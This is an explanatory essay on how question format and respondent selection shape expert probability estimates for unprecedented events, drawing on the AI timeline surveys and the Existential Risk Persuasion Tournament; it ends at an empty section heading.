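# Framing Effects in Expert Elicitation of Probabilities for Unprecedented Events

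## Probabilities from judgement, and what a framing effect is

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting numerical judgements, usually probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge. Conservation biologists and climate scientists use it when they have few measurements. It matters most for events that have never happened, such as the arrival of human-level AI or a biological attack that kills millions, because no measurements of them exist. A long-standing weakness of the method is that the answer depends partly on how the organisers put the question.

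A survey of AI researchers from autumn 2023 shows the problem. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They randomly assigned half the respondents to a fixed-probability question, which listed three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and these respondents estimated how many years would pass before HLMI became that likely. The other half answered a fixed-year question, which listed three dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead), and estimated the probability of HLMI by each. The 50% point was 17 years away in the fixed-probability answers and 34 years away in the fixed-year answers.

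### Probability without a track record

Most everyday probabilities come from counting. To estimate the chance that a driver will crash, an insurer looks up how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are the reference class, and their crash rate is the base rate. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) calls this the frequentist notion of probability. This notion works poorly for events that happen only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the standard example of a coin tossed once, where the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1 whether or not the coin is fair. The problem is worse for an unprecedented event, because its frequency so far is zero, yet few people would conclude that it is impossible.

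The alternative is to treat a probability as a degree of belief. On this subjective (or Bayesian) view, "a 20% chance of collapse by 2060" describes how confident a particular person is, given what that person knows. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to make this measurable. For example, a ticket might pay £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If an expert would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 20p, the expert's probability is 20%.

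Analysts sometimes try to work around the missing base rate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and the relation between size and frequency lets them estimate the rate of large impacts that nobody has seen. For other events, analysts identify a chain of steps that do have precedents and multiply the probabilities along it. Beard and colleagues describe how two sets of researchers did this for the risk that influenza research sets off a pandemic, with a laboratory infection as one step and a containment failure as the next. Both used the same simple model, but its inputs still required judgement, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

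### A belief as a curve

An expert's beliefs about when an event will happen can be described by a cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each year. For example, a glaciologist might give the collapse of a particular ice shelf a 10% chance of happening by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2120. Plotting these probabilities against the years and joining the points with a rising line gives her CDF.

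A quantile is the year at which this curve reaches a given probability. Her 10% quantile is 2035, her 50% quantile, or median, is 2060, and her 90% quantile is 2120. She thinks the collapse is as likely to happen by 2060 as to happen later or never, and she gives it an 80% chance of happening between 2035 and 2120. A fixed-year question names a year, such as 2060, and asks for the probability that the collapse happens by then, while a fixed-probability question names a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year. If she has one curve in her head and reports it faithfully, both kinds of question will give points on the same curve.

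The 90% quantile does not exist if she thinks there is a 20% chance that the shelf never collapses, because her curve then levels off at 80%. Some respondents in the 2023 AI survey had this problem and typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100 million years.

### Coherence, calibration and the Brier score

A person's probabilities are coherent if, taken together, they obey the rules of probability. "By 2060" includes "by 2040", so the probability for 2060 can't be lower than the probability for 2040. Suppose the glaciologist says 40% by 2040 and 30% by 2060. A bettor who takes her numbers as prices sells her the 2040 ticket for 40p and buys the 2060 ticket from her for 30p, gaining 10p. If the shelf collapses by 2040, both tickets pay and cancel out. If it collapses between the two dates, only the bettor's ticket pays, and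 if it survives past 2060, neither does. She therefore loses at least 10p in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and it is a theorem that nobody can make one against a person whose probabilities are coherent.

In the 2023 survey, 196 of the 2,778 respondents broke this rule by giving probabilities that fell as the date moved later, and Grace and colleagues deleted those answers as errors. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey linked incoherence to framing in 1926. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he thought absurd.

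Coherence is a weak requirement, though, since a person can be certain of something absurd and still be coherent. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, and calibration alone isn't enough. Someone who gives every day the yearly average chance of rain can be well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

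A scoring rule grades each forecast against what happened. The usual one is the Brier score, and Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, define it as the sum of squared gaps between forecast and outcome, with 1 for what happened and 0 for what did not. Their example is a forecaster who gave Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of still being president of Syria at the end of 2016 and a 40% chance of being out. He stayed, so the score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. Had he gone, it would have been (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.72. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and a shrug of 50–50 always earns 0.5. (Some writers count only one of the two terms, which halves everything. The chapter itself prints 0.16 and 0.36.)

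Squaring the errors makes honest reporting the best strategy. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. But scoring requires an outcome, and for human extinction or a first collapse, either there is no outcome yet or nobody would be left to score the forecast.

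### The strict definition

The study of framing began with choices. The most famous example comes from *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), in which participants were told that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most chose to save 200 for certain. A second group was offered the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most chose the gamble. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) saw such reversals as violations of invariance, the principle that a rational choice should not depend on how the options are described.

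For probabilities, a framing effect is likewise a systematic difference between the answers to logically equivalent questions, meaning questions where any answer to one fixes the answer to the other. The two formats in the AI survey are nearly equivalent in this sense. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), reporting an earlier round of the same survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, pointed out that the formats pick out different points on a respondent's CDF but are otherwise equivalent, and that respondents did not treat them as equivalent. The different points matter a little because the analyst has to fit a curve through them, and the fitting can account for some of the gap between the answers.

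Several other things look like framing effects. The most common is asking about two different events. An expert who gives 20% to a pandemic with a million deaths and 5% to one with a hundred million is being consistent, since the events differ. When the wording changes, it can be hard to tell whether two descriptions refer to the same event, and researchers often have to debate this before they compare the answers.

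Probability judgements are also noisy. A person asked the same question twice, a month apart, will often give different answers. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, model a judgement as a count over a small sample drawn by the mind, so fewer draws give a rougher answer. Averaging the answers of a large group reduces pure noise, which has no consistent direction, but does not reduce a framing effect.

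A framing effect also differs from real disagreement, in which two experts read identical words and answer 1% and 30% because they hold different views of the world. Random assignment puts optimists and pessimists in both halves of the sample in about the same proportions, so a large gap between the halves has to come from the wording of the question.

None of this shows that the respondents are irrational. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that logical equivalence is the wrong test for that. People rate minced beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". The labels have the same literal content, but if speakers tend to say "lean" when the beef is leaner than usual, the choice of label is evidence about the beef, and a listener following Bayes' rule should use it. Sher and McKenzie therefore propose a test of information equivalence,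 under which two descriptions are equivalent only if the choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this account with the older one, in which "lean" simply has nicer associations.

A questionnaire that offers 10, 20 and 40 years may suggest to respondents that well-informed people consider those dates worth asking about. Leaning towards those dates may be sensible, but it is still a framing effect in the strict sense. It is also a problem for anyone reading the results, because part of the "expert view" came from the person who wrote the questions.

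### Is there a number to elicit?

One reason to ask for numerical probabilities anyway is that words can be misunderstood. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff privately put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chances at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to Mellers and colleagues, the officer who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", and Kennedy allegedly took it more favourably. Vague words also hide disagreement, since two people can both call a risk "possible" while one means 5% and the other 45%.

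There is also evidence that probabilities for one-off events can be informative. In forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for over 500 geopolitical events. The combined forecasts of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. When Mellers and colleagues rounded the best performers' forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points, accuracy got worse, so the finer distinctions contained some information.

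Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, distinguished roulette and life expectancy from matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability for the second group: "We simply do not know." Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same point about human extinction through AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases or from a trustworthy model of how the event would happen. Extinction through AI offers neither, which leaves only "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good record on elections doesn't help, they add, because nobody would trust a brilliant election forecaster's prediction that aliens will land within the year on the basis of that record.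 They object to the use of such numbers in public policy, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise.

The tournament results don't really answer this objection, because wars, treaties and changes of leader have precedents. But a decision still implies a probability when people refuse to state one. A government that spends nothing on a threat has acted as if the threat were small or nothing could be done about it. Keynes acknowledged that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had done the calculation.

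How to interpret a framing effect depends largely on whether the expert had a precise probability in mind before being asked. De Finetti's betting test assumes exactly one fair price for each ticket, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a person may have no such price, or may find a whole range of prices acceptable. Suppose an expert's honest opinion is "somewhere between 2% and 20%". One format may elicit 4% and another 15% without the expert changing their mind or making a mistake, because each format led them to a different point in the range. If experts held sharp beliefs, well-made equivalent questions should give nearly the same answer, so the size of framing effects is evidence on whether the sceptics are right.

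### What can be checked in advance

Coherence is the easiest standard to check because it needs only the answers. Zhu and colleagues cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. Whether coherent people are also more accurate has to be tested, and earlier studies of doctors and economists had found no link. Zhu and colleagues asked 268 people, from poker novices to regular players, how often various three-card combinations turn up. They measured incoherence by how far a person's probabilities for an exhaustive set of alternatives were from adding up to one, and compared it with accuracy on separate sets of questions. Coherence and accuracy were positively correlated in all three groups, and 27 of the 30 correlations among the experienced players were statistically significant. However, cards have known odds, and an expert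 on ice sheets can give coherent probabilities that are badly wrong.

Forecasts of distant events cannot be scored yet, so the natural substitute is accuracy on nearer questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 put 172 short-run and long-run questions to 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people selected for an outstanding record on short-run questions). *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, by the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. The correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero.

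For very small probabilities, this check can fail even in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

Organisers can test whether judgements are stable across formats without knowing the outcome, by putting equivalent questions to random halves of the same group and comparing the answers. Judgements can pass this test. Zhu and colleagues also asked their participants about coloured balls in an urn, with the same odds as the cards, and found no sign of a difference in accuracy or coherence between the two versions, even among the 32 people who hadn't noticed that the tasks matched. The AI timing forecasts fail the test. Failing doesn't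 show which format is better, and agreement would not prove that either was right, since both could share the same mistake. In 2017 Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which format was more accurate, so they averaged the two, and the 2023 survey again weighted them equally.

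## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Let F(t) be an expert's CDF, the probability they give to the event happening within t years from now. A fixed-year question asks for F(t) at a given t, and a fixed-probability question asks for the t at which F(t) reaches a given p. Because F never decreases, an expert who gives the event at least a 50% chance within 20 years must also put their 50% date at most 20 years away, and vice versa.

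The same goes for a group. If the median answer to "in how many years will the chance reach 50%?" is 20, then half of the respondents have curves that reach 50% within 20 years. If the median answer in another group to "what is the chance within 40 years?" is 50%, then half of those respondents have curves that reach 50% within 40 years. Both results give the time within which half of a group's curves reach 50%. If an organiser splits one group at random and gives each half a different format, the two times should agree, apart from chance differences between the halves.

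### How the AI survey makes the comparison

The largest body of evidence on this comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% of those they reached took part. Respondents gave three year-probability pairs for every milestone they saw, in a randomly assigned format. The milestones included HLMI, the full automation of labour (FAOL), four single occupations and 39 narrower tasks such as folding laundry.

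For most milestones, the fixed-year format listed 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the last interval was 40 years because of a mistake in an early round, which Grace and colleagues kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

Each person saw only one format throughout. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, this was to reduce confusion. It also stops people from noticing the conflict and adjusting their second answer to match their first. But because nobody answers the same question both ways, the data can show that two random halves disagree, but not how far any one researcher would contradict themselves.

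The analysts fit a gamma distribution to each person's three answers to get a full curve. Gamma distributions describe waiting times, and each is defined by a shape and a scale. For each person, the software searches for the shape and scale that minimise the sum of (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², where tᵢ and pᵢ are that person's three years and probabilities, and F(tᵢ) is the fitted probability that the event happens by year tᵢ. The analysts then average everyone's curves year by year and find the year when the average crosses 50%.

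A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, blames the squared-error rule, which treats a small miss near 100% as no worse than the same miss near 50%, although it changes the odds far more. He refitted the 2023 data with a rule that penalises such misses properly, and again with flexible curves that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed either time. Curve-fitting is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between the formats, and the unfitted answers below settle the question.

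### The gap in each round

In 2016 Grace and colleagues found a format effect in every forecasting question they asked, and in their pilot studies too. For HLMI, they measured it with a regression on the logarithm of each person's 50% date, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and the region where the person had studied. The coefficient on the fixed-probability format was −0.34, which means this format produced dates about 29% sooner (e to the power −0.34 is 0.71). The estimate was rough, with a standard error of 0.17, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from almost no difference to dates half as far away.

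In 2019 a separate team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*), repeated the comparison with 296 researchers. They asked about a slightly easier milestone, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Timelines were 57% shorter in the fixed-probability format. In a model that included respondents' backgrounds and the features of the questionnaire, the format was the only significant predictor of timeline length.

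The fixed-year format again gave later dates in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, the 837 fixed-year respondents put HLMI 34 years away, in 2057, while the 875 fixed-probability respondents put it 17 years away, in 2040.

The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year drop in the combined forecast, from 2060 to 2047, that drew most attention to the 2023 results. The drop is still believable. Grace and colleagues tested it among fixed-probability respondents only, which kept the format the same in both years, and found it highly significant. Even the 34-year forecast from the format that gave later dates was shorter than the 37-year combined forecast from 2022. So the survey can track a change in opinion as long as the format stays the same, but it is much worse at measuring the opinion itself.

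*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) also used both formats to ask about the arrival of AI systems that have subjective experience. The medians from the two formats should not be compared in the same way. Among researchers asked about given dates, the median estimate was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The 50% point in that format could therefore lie anywhere between those years, and almost any 50% date from the other format would be compatible with it. Respondents could also say that such systems would never exist, and the median researcher gave that a 10% chance.

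### The answers before any curve-fitting

Adamczewski published the raw answers from 2023, which show the gap without any fitted curves. The median fixed-probability respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. The median fixed-year respondent gave it 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. The gap is clearest at 20 years, where the medians were 50% and 30%.

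He also gives the 15th and 85th percentiles, the answers that 15% and 85% of respondents did not exceed. The reasoning about medians applies to these too, so they show whether the format affects people with early and late timelines alike.

| Share of respondents | Chance of HLMI they reach | Fixed-probability format | Fixed-year format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | at least 50% | within 7 years | within 10 years |
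| 50% | at least 10% | within 5 years | within 10 years |
| 50% | at least 50% | within 20 years | within 40 years |
| 85% | at least 10% | within 20 years | within 40 years |

In three of the four rows, the fixed-year format exactly doubles the wait. The remaining median, 30% within 20 years, also fits the pattern. Halving the 20 years gives 10, which is the geometric midpoint of 5 and 20, just as 30% is midway between 10% and 50%. The shift was smaller among people with the earliest timelines, from 7 years to 10. The pattern is this neat partly because people like to answer in fives and tens.

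The gap also appears for milestones expected much sooner than HLMI. In the fixed-year format, half of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, compared with about 85% of respondents in the fixed-probability format. Respondents also disagreed widely within each format. The middle half of the fixed-year answers for 2043 ranged from 30% to 90%.

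Respondents expected FAOL much later than HLMI, and the gap between the two formats is narrower for FAOL at the one point where they can be compared, a 10% chance. The median fixed-probability respondent put that chance 40 years away, while the median fixed-year answer was 10% at 50 years. The formats can't be compared at higher probabilities because 50 years was the last date in the fixed-year format. In the fixed-probability format, the median date for a 50% chance was 70 years away.

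### Experiments with known answers

None of this shows which format is better, because nobody knows when HLMI will arrive. Psychologists and decision analysts have compared the two formats on quantities whose true values they could look up, such as populations and distances. Instead of a fixed-year question, they asked a "fixed-value" question, giving a value such as 5 million people and asking for the probability that the true figure was lower.

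Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1978), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions on Continuous Variables*, used almanac questions. Some participants named the values that matched given probabilities, including 1% and 99%. About 2% of the true answers should have fallen outside the range between those two values, but about a third did. Other participants saw the values and supplied probabilities or odds, and only about 5% of the true answers fell outside the 1% to 99% range. People who name values for given probabilities give ranges that are much too narrow, a form of overconfidence that mostly disappeared when participants gave probabilities for stated values instead.

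Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) found the same split in *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*. People who produced an interval meant to contain the answer with a given probability were badly overconfident, while people who judged how likely a statement about the same sort of quantity was to be true were much closer to calibrated. A follow-up by Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) isolated the cause by using the same intervals for both tasks. Participants were overconfident when they produced the intervals, but the overconfidence almost vanished when they judged the probability that those intervals contained the answer.

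Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, had participants compare bets on an uncertain quantity with bets on a probability wheel, a spinner with a coloured sector. One version kept the sector the same size and changed the value of the quantity, while the other kept the value fixed and changed the sector. The fixed-value version was slightly but consistently better. It produced more accurate answers with fewer contradictions, it took a little less time, and most participants preferred it.

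Juslin and his colleagues later proposed an explanation in which people consult a small sample of cases from memory and treat it as if it were the whole population. Suppose someone can recall four countries that resemble the one in the question. When all five are ranked by population, the new country is equally likely to take any of the five places, and three of those places lie between the smallest and the largest of the remembered four. The remembered range therefore includes the new country only 60% of the time, so a person who offers it as a 90% range is overconfident. If the same person is asked how likely the population is to be below 5 million, and one of the same four countries is below that figure, the answer is 25%. Such an answer will often be off, but it is right on average, since a small sample is as likely to contain too many small countries as too few.

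I think this evidence only tentatively suggests that the fixed-year format is better and that the later dates for HLMI are more trustworthy, because of details in the experiments.

Experimenters who know the true population of a country tend to offer values near it, which participants can use as a hint. The 10, 20 and 40 years offered to AI researchers could not serve as such a hint, because the people who picked them knew no more about the answer than the respondents did. The experiments also mainly concern the width of people's ranges, whereas the AI formats differ mainly in how far in the future the range falls. For HLMI the ranges look equally wide in proportion, since the 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date in both formats.

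### Where the gap might come from

One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number is in view. A fixed-year respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that the answer lies in that range and spread the probabilities over it. This would make forecasts later for milestones the respondent expects soon, and should make them earlier for milestones expected long after the last date. For FAOL, the median 50% date in the fixed-probability format was 70 years away, and the last date offered in the fixed-year format was 50 years away. If anchoring on the dates were the only cause, the fixed-year forecast should have been earlier than the fixed-probability one. Instead it was later, with a 10% chance at 50 years rather than 40. Anchoring may have narrowed that gap, but it can't have created it. A proper test would randomly assign different dates to different respondents,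 but in 2023 everyone who answered a given fixed-year question saw the same ones.

Some people also write 50% when they mean they have no idea. Habits like this pull fixed-year answers towards the middle of the scale, which would make near milestones seem further off. The salesperson answers fit this well, but the HLMI answers do not. The fixed-probability medians for HLMI (10% within 5 years, 50% within 20) imply a chance of roughly 25% within 10 years. A pull towards the middle would raise that figure, but the median fixed-year answer was 10%.

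The laboratory studies suggest that fixed-probability respondents settle on a first guess for the 50% date and then place the 10% and 90% dates too close to it. This would make their 90% dates too early, which fits the salesperson data. More than 85% of fixed-probability respondents gave a 90% date before 2073, while the median fixed-year respondent put the chance by 2073 at 90%. But it should also make their 10% dates too late, and for HLMI the 10% date was earlier than in the fixed-year format. It also doesn't explain why the first guess was 20 years in one half of the sample and 40 in the other.

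Misreading the question may explain part of the difference between the two framings. Some fixed-year respondents seem to have treated the three dates as rival answers and divided 100% among them, such as 10% for the first, 30% for the second and 60% for the third. Read as cumulative probabilities, those numbers give a 60% chance by the last date, when the respondent meant 100%. Grace and colleagues removed answers that added up to 100% only if the same person had also given falling probabilities somewhere in the survey. Respondents who made the mistake but gave rising numbers throughout stayed in the data, and their answers made the fixed-year forecast later. The published results don't show how many people did this.

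The fixed-probability format has its own flaw: it assumes that the chance will one day reach 90%. Doubters could type "never", but very few did. The mean answer for the 90% date of HLMI was about 457,000 years, and since the analysts recorded "never" as 100 million years, four such answers among 875 are enough to produce that mean. Almost every respondent may have been at least 90% sure that HLMI would come eventually, but some doubters may also have typed a number because the form had a box for one. In the fixed-year format, a respondent with the same doubts only has to write a low percentage.

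Unlike these accounts, a pull towards the present would predict that the whole HLMI forecast stretches by about the same factor. Respondents asked "how many years until" count upwards from zero, and if they stop at the first number that sounds plausible, all their dates will be too early by a similar proportion. Fixed-year respondents start from a distant date and judge whether the event will have happened by then, and those who can't picture how it would happen may give a low probability. This is a guess, and the smaller stretch for FAOL counts against it. If it is right, neither format reveals a belief that respondents held before they were asked. Adamczewski remarks that purists might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree.

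### Which format came nearer

AI has since reached some of the milestones in the 2023 survey, which allows a crude test. Grace and colleagues reported a combined forecast that gave AI at least even odds by 2028 of building a payment-processing site from scratch and of fine-tuning a language model unaided. Today's AI agents, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, can do this kind of work.

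The published task forecasts combine both formats, so the formats can't be scored separately on each milestone. But fixed-year questions produced systematically later forecasts, so when a milestone arrives early, the fixed-probability forecast is nearly always closer. The fixed-probability format has been more accurate on the milestones reached so far.

The win is weak evidence, because only three years have passed since the survey. A milestone that people expected in 2035 can already have arrived early but can't yet have arrived late, so scoring now counts the forecasts that were too slow and leaves out the ones that will turn out too fast. A respondent who had written "next year" for every task would score well. The milestones also aren't independent. Many were reached because of the same rapid improvement in language models, so ten early arrivals may count as only one piece of evidence.

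An earlier round could easily have given the opposite result. In 2016 the combined forecast for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee was 5.6 years, which meant early 2022, but respondents in 2023 still placed it in the future. Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 forecasts with later ones for 18 tasks, and 15 of the forecasts had moved later. Judging the formats in 2022 by the tasks already overdue would have favoured the fixed-year format.

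A fair test counts the events that don't happen as well as those that do, and a single event is weak evidence. For example, the median forecast for HLMI within 20 years was 50% in the fixed-probability format and 30% in the fixed-year format. If HLMI arrives by 2043, the evidence favours the fixed-probability format by 5 to 3, and if it doesn't, the evidence favours the fixed-year format by 7 to 5.

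## Who is asked: experts, superforecasters and the public

When organisers split one sample at random and word the question differently for each half, a large gap between the answers must come from the wording. A gap between two groups, such as AI researchers and the general public, has more possible causes. The organisers may have invited people with a particular outlook, or such people may have been more likely to reply. One group may also know something the other doesn't. Only a difference in knowledge is a reason to prefer one group's answer, so it helps to check for the other causes first.

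### Who replied to the AI survey

The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 15%, which is ordinary for such a long mailing list but leaves a lot of room for error. Of those who responded, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction. The share among all invited researchers could be anywhere from about 6%, if everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, to about 91%, if they all would have given at least 10%.

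Grace and colleagues tried to keep invitees' opinions about AI from affecting whether they took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They also offered everyone $50, after a pilot in which paid invitees replied much more often than unpaid ones. The vague description can't have worked on everybody, since the emails linked to earlier rounds that had attracted a lot of public attention.

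They then used public information to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Most of these traits were not significantly linked to forecasts, so the imbalances probably had little effect on the results.

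Public records don't show what the people who didn't respond think about AI. The best evidence is that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. That rules out a sample dominated by people with a strong interest in the subject, but a milder skew toward them is still possible. On the extinction questions, the median answer was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the matter and 5% among those who had thought little about it. If interested people were somewhat more likely to reply, the survey's extinction figures are somewhat too high.

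Where respondents had studied made a bigger difference to their HLMI dates. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the other respondents. Asian-educated researchers also gave earlier dates than North American-educated ones in 2016 and 2022. In 2016 they expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 for the North American group. Their median probability of extinction was also higher, at 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in North America or Europe.

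This gap is unlikely to come from expertise, because everyone was invited for having a paper at one of six leading venues. But the gap makes the result depend on who is invited. About 39% of the respondents whose region is known had studied in Asia, and leaving them out would have made the combined forecast about four years later. Differences in reply rates had a smaller effect. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and a rough correction for this moves the forecast by less than a year. Both effects are small next to the 17-year difference between the two question formats.

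### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI researchers know about AI, but most have no record as forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields including AI, nuclear war, biological threats and existential risk in general. From June to October, participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for reasons that helped others forecast better.

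Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. This method rewards metapredictions, or forecasts of what other participants will say. The idea is that if the other participants are also thinking hard about the question, a forecaster's best guide to their answers is an honest estimate of the truth.

The table gives each group's median probability that AI will have caused human extinction by each date. The public's figures come from a separate sample of educated people.

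| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' median for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. In percentage points, though, the gap grows from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. The medians are rough, since only 29 AI experts answered. The 95% confidence interval for the 2100 median runs from 0.49% to 10% for AI experts and from 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters, so the two barely overlap. Superforecasters also disagreed widely, with their highest answer for 2100 about 100 billion times their lowest one above zero.

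Knowledge of AI doesn't explain very well why the AI experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters, because people without that knowledge gave answers similar to the experts'. The median was 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally. The public's estimate was also 2%, but it deserves little weight because changing the answer scale moved the public's estimates of extinction risk by nearly six orders of magnitude. Even without the public's estimate, the superforecasters are the group that differs most from the others.

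A common objection to the expert figures is that the XPT's organisers recruited many people who were already worried about AI. Critics point to the experts' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

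But the worry may have come first, since someone who studies AI and concludes that it is dangerous has a good reason to seek out the movement. Excluding such people would remove experts because of their conclusions. The number of experts who attended meetups doesn't show whether they were worried before they went.

The briefing that participants read could also explain the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, but only if the experts were much more prone to anchoring. It listed seven earlier forecasts of the risk from AI, and four of them were 5%. The experts' median of 3% is close to that, so they may have anchored on it, but the superforecasters read the same list and ended up far below 5%.

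The tournament also tested whether arguments could close the gap, and they barely narrowed it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views once they no longer had to fear that events would prove them wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate is a mistake, but the difference between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who expects the danger to come from much more capable AI would also give low numbers for 2030 and high ones for 2100.

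### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, the organisers could score some of the XPT's shorter-run questions, and the largest surprises were about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
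| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But like the milestones in the AI survey, they aren't independent, and if they amount to a single surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

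On the climate questions, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Their advantage there might come from general optimism about technology rather than special insight.

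Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly.

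### A standing panel

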